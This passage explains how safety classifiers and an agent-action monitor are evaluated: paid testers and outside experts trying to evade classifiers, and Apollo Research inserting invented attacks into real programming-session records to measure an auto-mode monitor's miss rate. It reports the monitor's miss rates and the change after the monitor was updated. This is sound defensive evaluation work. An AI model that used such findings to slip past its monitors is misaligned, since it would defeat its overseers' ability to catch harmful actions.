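A measured hit rate depends on who was trying to avoid detection. Testers in Anthropic's paid program found no single method that worked on all eight target questions against a system with a small and a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the program did find such methods, with substantial effort and automated tools.

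Testing a monitor on attacks its developers have not seen gives a better estimate of its miss rate than reusing old ones. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting invented attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic then gave the monitor more information, such as whether a file's destination was public or private, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The updated monitor caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The added information made this more than a change of threshold, and the improvement carried over to attacks the developers had not prepared for. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything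 the agent would do unprompted.
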